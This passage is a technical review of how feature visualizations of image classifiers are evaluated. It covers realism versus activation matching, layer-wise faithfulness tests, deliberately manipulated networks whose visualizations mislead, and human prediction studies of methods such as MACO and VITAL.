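The fairest way to compare two methods is to match their activation before scoring realism. Most methods have a setting for this, such as $\beta$ in EnergyDPS, $\lambda$ in regularized optimization, and $\alpha$ in Vis-Lens, which controls how far the method moves a photograph towards a centre. For FFA, researchers could reduce BrainACTIV's step until its mean increase falls from 0.976 to 0.891, then compute FID on those images.

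A full curve of realism against activation would be better still, because the winner can depend on where we compare. The MACO ablation gives a rough illustration. Suppose that weakening Fourier's transformations gradually would move its FID and logit along a straight line between the two published results. We can then estimate Fourier's FID at each of MACO's logits:

| Logit | MACO's FID | Fourier's estimated FID |
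|---|---|---|
| 5.12 | 211.0 | 270 |
| 8.18 | 299.2 | 288 |
| 11.7 | 324.5 | 308 |

MACO would be clearly better at the lowest logit and somewhat worse at the two higher ones. The straight line is only a guess, which a few more Fourier runs could replace with measurements, but the estimates suggest that the published FIDs for complete MACO and complete Fourier do not settle which image representation is better.

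The activation level to match should come from photographs. For a class output, it could be the average logit of correctly classified photographs of the class. For an inner unit, it could be its activation on the photographs that excite it most, as in the DINOv3 experiment. Those photographs would also serve as a baseline at the same activation. Random photographs would no longer count as a perfect result, because they would not reach that level.

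Researchers should measure activation on the same files that they score for realism, after the same cropping and resizing. Otherwise, they may match activation on one version of the images and score realism on another. They should report the spread of activations as well as the mean. A method that produces half its images at activation 0 and half at 20 has the same mean as one that always reaches 10, but half of the first method's images are useless for learning what excites the unit.

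A learned prior still influences the results after activation levels are matched, so methods with and without one need to be compared separately. Matching also can't establish that a visualization is faithful, because an adversarial pattern can excite a unit as strongly as an image that clearly shows what the unit detects. Zhou and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, to mean high mean activation.

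## Tests of whether realistic visualizations are faithful

A feature visualization should explain how a network handles photographs. If the image looks nothing like a photograph, the network may process it differently and still reach the same output. For example, photographs of cats might raise the "cat" output through units for fur and ears, while a noise pattern raises it through many small contributions from units that cats hardly activate. Studying the noise would then reveal something true about the network, but not how it recognizes cats. This is the main argument for realistic visualizations, and researchers can test it by examining the network's internal activations.

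### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues ran such a test on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), using the 2017 visualization method of Olah and colleagues. They visualized class outputs because the class labels show which photographs should activate each one. They made ten visualizations for each of ten random classes and compared them with photographs that the network classified correctly. At each of 138 layers and sub-layers, they computed the Spearman correlation between the activations for two images, which is high if the same activations tend to be large for both.

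A correlation of, say, 0.3 means little by itself, so they rescaled the results:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. A cat visualization scores 1 if its activations in the layer are as similar to those of cat photographs as another cat photograph's would be, and 0 if they are no more similar than an airplane photograph's would be.

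The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

The evidence is strongest for the middle layers. In the last layers, some similarity is almost guaranteed, because the optimization raises the class output directly. A low score may not mean much in the first layers, which respond to edges and colours at particular positions. Two photographs with cats in different places may be little more alike there than photographs of a cat and an airplane, and the resulting tiny denominator makes the score very noisy. The researchers dropped layers where the denominator was below 0.01, but a denominator of 0.02 still multiplies any error in the correlations by 50. Olah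 and colleagues describe the middle layers as responding to parts of objects. Cat visualizations should therefore resemble cat photographs in these layers if they show what the network uses, but in many of them they did not.

To check whether the network treats any unfamiliar image this way, the researchers recomputed the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and from NINCO, which shows only things outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed two photographs of the same NINCO class much more similarly than it processed visualizations and ImageNet photographs. But both NINCO photographs came from the same dataset, whereas a visualization was always compared with images of another kind. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer parallel.

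The experiment covers only one network and one older method. The researchers recommend running it on every new method. It would be especially useful for MACO and VITAL, but neither method's original paper reports it.

### Networks with manipulated visualizations

The same researchers also built networks whose visualizations have nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs. Their first construction, the fooling circuit, uses the detector described earlier to tell photographs from visualizations. Let $F$ be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and $D$ that of a unit that responds to donuts. The detector outputs $E = 1$ for a photograph and $E = 0$ for a visualization. Three further units compute

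$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C,$$

where $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. For a photograph, $B$ is zero and $A = F$, so unit $A$ responds to feathers. During activation maximization, $C$ is zero and $A = D$, so the visualization of $A$ shows a donut.

The researchers applied this to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, so that every class output produced the visualization of a different class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs barely changed, falling from 69.146% to 68.744%. In another version, they stored pictures such as the Mona Lisa and a photograph of puppies in the weights, and the visualizations showed those pictures.

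A pooled FID cannot detect that visualizations have been swapped between units, although scores that use class labels can. Inner units have no class labels, so the realism of a visualization would not show that it belongs to a different unit.

The second construction needs no detector. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the researchers added a new unit to each existing one and gave it a bias so negative that its output is zero for every photograph. The new unit becomes active only when the activation goes well beyond what photographs produce, which usually happens during activation maximization. It then dominates the gradient and steers the image towards a picture the researchers chose. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change. The method also worked when the optimization started from a photograph instead of noise.

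These constructions show that a better realism score does not make a visualization faithful. However, both depend on a remaining difference between visualizations and photographs. If the detector classified every image in the optimization as a photograph, the visualization of unit $A$ would show feathers. If the optimization stopped at activations that photographs can reach, the added units would stay at zero. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this limit would defeat the second construction, but expect that someone determined to hide a network's behaviour would adapt. Greater realism could therefore make this kind of manipulation harder.

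But even perfect realism doesn't guarantee that a visualization is faithful. The researchers could make the bias less negative so that the added unit responds to the top 5% of photographs, and the photographs that activate the unit most would then be misleading too. The problem can also arise without an adversary. If a unit detects only the grass under the cows in its training photographs, a realistic visualization of a cow on grass would mislead viewers but still pass the layer test, as the researchers acknowledge.

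### What the most activating image can reveal

The paper also examines what a user could infer from a perfect visualization, meaning the image with the highest possible activation. Let $f$ be a unit that maps an image with $d$ pixel values in $[0,1]$ to an activation in $[0,1]$. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and tries to predict $f(x)$ for any other image $x$.

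Someone who always guesses the midpoint, $(f_{\max} + f_{\min})/2$, is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem shows that no method of reading the visualizations can guarantee anything better. For every such method and every unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ with exactly the same visualizations for which the prediction on some image is wrong by at least

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

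This holds if the user knows that $f$ is a neural network, piecewise linear, or monotonic. If the user knows that $f$ is convex, the guaranteed error falls only to a quarter of the range.

A single pixel is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose that the activation is lowest at $x = 0$ and highest at $x = 1$. One function could stay at the minimum until $x = 0.5$ and then climb in a straight line. Another could climb to the maximum by $x = 0.5$ and stay there. Their visualizations are identical, but at $x = 0.5$ the first has the lowest possible activation and the second has the highest, so the user can't tell from the visualizations which extreme the activation is closer to.

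Visualizations determine the function if it is constant, or if it has one input and its graph is a straight line. Knowing that the activation changes slowly from one image to another can also help the user tell whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, but knowing that the visualization looks realistic does not help. The researchers note that the argument also applies to showing people the photographs that activate a unit most, so the problem is seeing only the extremes.

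The theorem is about the worst case, and the image on which the prediction fails may be noise that nobody cares about. The theorem doesn't show how often trained networks behave like the counterexamples, although the researchers point out that these are simple functions that a network could easily learn. People can still predict many units well if the units happen to behave as they expect, but they can't tell from the visualization alone which units do.

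### When the faithful image is unnatural

Requiring realism can also rule out the correct visualization. A unit might respond to a fine checkerboard, which concentrates its energy in a few high frequencies. MACO cannot produce a pure checkerboard because it fixes the magnitude of each frequency. Fel and colleagues expect a more informative image to get a lower score in this situation.

Their own visualizations of a ViT may contain an example. They show what the researchers call phantom objects, which they take as a sign that the network ignores hue, probably because its training images had randomly altered colours. If this interpretation is right, correcting an object's strange colour would make it more realistic but remove the evidence that the network ignores hue. Recolouring photographs and checking whether the class scores stay the same would test the interpretation.

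Many spurious cues look natural, though. Görgün and colleagues found that one of the neurons most relevant to ResNet50's "pineapple" output seems to detect groups of fruit. They suspect overfitting, because many training photographs of pineapples show such groups. A realistic picture of assorted fruit shows this cue well. In the same network, grass is one of the five most important concepts for the "rabbit" class, and a realistic image can show grass too. The case against requiring realism is therefore strongest for patterns that photographs rarely contain, such as fine grids or adversarial noise.

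How much those patterns matter depends on which inputs someone cares about. Someone studying how a network sorts holiday photographs can ignore a checkerboard that never appears in them, but the same checkerboard may be the most useful thing a visualization could show someone worried about attacks on the network.

### Measuring closeness inside the target network

A defender of realism could reply that a visualization only has to produce natural activations in the target network's middle layers, even if it looks unnatural to us. Geirhos and colleagues similarly accept differences in low-level features but expect similarity in the middle and later layers. This is a better requirement than looking natural to us. If a network has discarded hue by its middle layers, a blue dog and an otherwise identical brown one will produce the same activations there, so the visualization's colour will not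 lower its score.

The requirement still fails for units that respond to one part of a scene, such as GoogLeNet's unit for fur texture. Photographs of dogs also activate units for eyes, legs and lawns, while a bare patch of fur does not. Comparing whole layers would give the patch a poor score for leaving out everything irrelevant to the fur unit.

Weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit would help, as VITAL does when generating images. Görgün and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that detects ears. In an earlier block of the network, one channel responds to the ears in a photograph and another to the background, but only the first contributes to the neuron's activation. A weighted comparison would not penalize a visualization for leaving out the background, but its accuracy would depend on the quality of the relevance estimates.

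Middle-layer closeness isn't enough to show that a visualization is faithful either. An ordinary photograph of a cat would score about 1 on the layer test for the "cat" output, whether the network relies on the ears, the fur or the sofa underneath. VITAL would also have the same circular advantage on this test as when FID uses the target network's features.

### How strongly inner neurons respond to their visualizations

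A more direct check is to measure whether a visualization activates its unit as strongly as photographs do. Görgün and colleagues did this for 90 inner neurons of a ResNet50. For each neuron, they compared three visualizations from each method with the 50 ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most.

One of their measures is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen visualization activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph from the 50, with ties counting as half:

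$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(s(x) > s(y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x) = s(y)\big),$$

where $s$ is the neuron's activation, $x$ a visualization and $y$ a photograph. The other measure, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the average activation for the visualizations minus the average for the photographs.

| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 0.556 | 0.159 |
| Fourier | 0.307 | −0.812 |
| MACO | 0.256 | −0.968 |

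An AUC below 0.5 means that the visualizations usually activate the neuron less than its top photographs do. MACO's images activate it more in only about a quarter of the comparisons. They could still activate the neuron, because they are being compared with the 50 photographs that activate it most in a very large collection. A visualization could activate it more than almost every photograph in ImageNet does and still have an AUC of zero. Comparing the same visualizations with random photographs would show how selective the neuron's response is.

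The low AUCs are still surprising, because both methods are designed to maximize activation. The construction with silent units worked on a ResNet-50 because visualizations activated its units far more than any photograph did. If the researchers optimized crops but measured activation on whole images, the low AUCs may come from a mismatch in scale. The same mismatch could explain why ResNet50 so rarely recognized these methods' class visualizations. Measuring activation on similar crops would show whether the images or the measurement caused the low AUCs.

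VITAL's AUC of slightly more than 0.5 is close to what its design should produce, because VITAL imitates the activations of the 50 image patches that excite a neuron most, and many of these patches may come from the same photographs used for the comparison. The result shows that the optimization reached its target, but it doesn't show that VITAL's images have the right content.

### Can people predict what the network will do?

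If a visualization explains a unit, people who have seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this for inner channels of Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images that activate a channel very strongly or very weakly, then guessed which of two new photographs activates it strongly. The reference images were either visualizations made with the 2017 method or photographs.

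In the main experiment, ten people were right 82% (± 4 percentage points) of the time with visualizations and 92% (± 2) with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. People were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs. When participants saw only one reference image, their accuracy fell to 65% with a visualization and 73% with a photograph. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

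Even images that nobody would mistake for photographs helped people predict the network's responses. The 82% is probably near the upper limit for these images, since the researchers chose photographs with extreme activations to make the task as easy as possible.

Fel and colleagues attribute the advantage of photographs partly to the lack of realism in visualizations. The experiment can't confirm this, because the reference photographs were selected in the same way as the correct answers, as natural images with very high activation. If a channel detects dogs' ears, both will usually show whole dogs, often in similar surroundings, and a participant can match the dogs without noticing the ears. To isolate realism, researchers would have to compare visualizations that differ in realism but not in content or activation.

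A 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues used a task in which this kind of matching is less useful. Participants see two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and choose the copy that activates the unit more. As Fel and colleagues describe the design, one square is placed where it lowers the unit's activation most, and the other where it leaves the activation as high as possible. To choose correctly, participants need to know which part of the photograph matters. According to the conclusion quoted in *Don't trust your eyes*, the study found no evidence that a widely used visualization method gave people a better causal understanding of units than simple alternatives did.

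### The occlusion task with newer methods

Fel and colleagues used the occlusion task to evaluate MACO. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who performed significantly below chance, leaving 174. Each person saw MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, Fourier images or no visualizations. Everyone judged 57 pairs of photographs, covering 19 class outputs in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT).

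The researchers first tried the original placement of the squares in a pilot with 42 people. Even participants who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time, because the harmless square often covered only background. In the main study, they placed that square on another object or on a different part of the same object.

Both versions of MACO helped. Compared with people who saw no visualizations, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.0 times as high with the mask and 2.5 times as high without it. For example, if people without visualizations were right 70% of the time, people with MACO would be right about 82% of the time with the mask and 85% without it. Compared with Fourier images, the odds were 1.5 times as high with the mask and 1.9 times as high without it.

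Fourier may have helped, even though it did not differ significantly from no visualization. The published differences imply that it raised the odds by about 30%. If the standard error was the same as in the other comparisons, this is about two standard errors, which would be borderline in a single test and is not significant after correction for multiple tests. The study is stronger evidence that MACO helps more than Fourier than that Fourier doesn't help.

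The ViT was the hardest network to predict. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO, but not Fourier, helps people understand deeper models. However, they fitted a statistical model in which each method has the same effect on all three networks, so their analysis doesn't show whether either method works on the ViT.

Because the study used only class outputs, participants could often answer by recognizing the label. If a visualization looks like a llama, the obvious choice is the photograph in which the llama is less hidden. That choice is right whenever the network also relies on the llama, so participants can answer correctly without knowing anything else about the network. Inner units make a better test because they have no labels to recognize.

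Görgün and colleagues ran an occlusion study with 42 people on four class outputs and nine inner neurons of a ResNet50. The study had no condition without visualizations. The table compares its results with the scores for the same methods. The FID and CLIP scores cover all 1,000 classes, not just the four in the study.

| Method | FID, class outputs | CLIP accuracy, class outputs | Correct predictions, class outputs | AUC, inner neurons | Correct predictions, inner neurons |
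|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 35.76 | 29.90% | 100% | – | – |
| VITAL | 58.79 | 66.62% | 100% | 0.556 | 95.24% |
| MACO | 360.74 | 12.87% | 92.86% | 0.256 | 88.89% |
| Fourier | 422.44 | 6.73% | 90.48% | 0.307 | 87.30% |

Methods with a better FID also led to more correct predictions, but the differences are small. The percentages for class outputs are consistent with 42 answers per method, in which case MACO would have three fewer correct answers than VITAL and one more than Fourier. For inner neurons, the percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, and VITAL would have eight more correct answers than MACO. Even if all these answers were independent, that difference would be slightly less than two standard errors.

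The task was probably too easy to separate the methods. People made no mistakes with DeepInversion's images, although CLIP recognizes fewer than a third of them. If the squares were placed as in the pilot for the MACO study, people might have reached about 83% accuracy without any visualization, not far below the results with Fourier. A group that saw no visualizations would have shown how accurate people were without them.

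### Recognizing the label

The larger study by Görgün and colleagues, with 58 people, didn't ask anyone to predict the network's behaviour. It had three parts:

- Participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's visualization matched it, for ten classes.
- They rated how well visualizations by VITAL and MACO matched the image patches that most activate an inner neuron, for ten neurons.
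- They described visualizations in their own words, and a text encoder measured how close each description was to the true class name.

VITAL did best in all three parts. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods', and its weaker images, at the 5% quantile, scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

The third part is a good test of recognizability because participants didn't know the intended class. But like CLIP accuracy, it gives high scores to images that show the labelled class, whether or not the network relies on that content.

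The second part comes closer to testing faithfulness, since the patches show what activates the neuron. It is also circular, because VITAL makes its images by matching the activations of this kind of patch. A high rating shows that people can see the match, but not which feature of the patches the neuron responds to. Someone would need to know that feature to predict the neuron's response to a new photograph.

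### Comparing realism and prediction unit by unit

None of these papers correlates realism scores with people's accuracy across units. Comparing whole methods is a poor substitute, because methods differ in many ways besides realism. Comparisons between networks are also inconclusive. MACO's images have a better FID for the ViT than for ResNetV2, yet participants in the MACO study found the ViT harder to predict than a ResNet50. This is only weak evidence that a network with a better FID can be harder to predict, because the two ResNets are different models and the result also includes people who saw Fourier images or none.

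The closest existing analysis, by Geirhos and colleagues, examines how linear a unit's response is rather than how realistic its visualizations are. Some units have nearly linear responses, so the direction that raises their activation hardly changes as the image changes. Geirhos and colleagues expected such units to be easier to understand from visualizations. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they ran activation maximization from 20 strongly activating photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients. They compared these angles with published data on how well people had predicted each unit's responses with the help of visualizations.

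Smaller angles at the start of the optimization were associated with better predictions (Spearman correlation of −0.36, $p = 0.001$). The relationship weakened when the researchers included later steps, and a second measure, based on how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no correlation (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

The same data could test whether people predict a unit more accurately when its visualizations are more realistic. The test would correlate people's accuracy with the distance from each unit's visualizations to the photographs that activate it most, preferably measured in several reference networks. The analysis should control for activation and for how well people predict the unit from photographs, since some units are easy to understand whatever images people see. With 84 units, a correlation of about 0.3 would probably be detectable.
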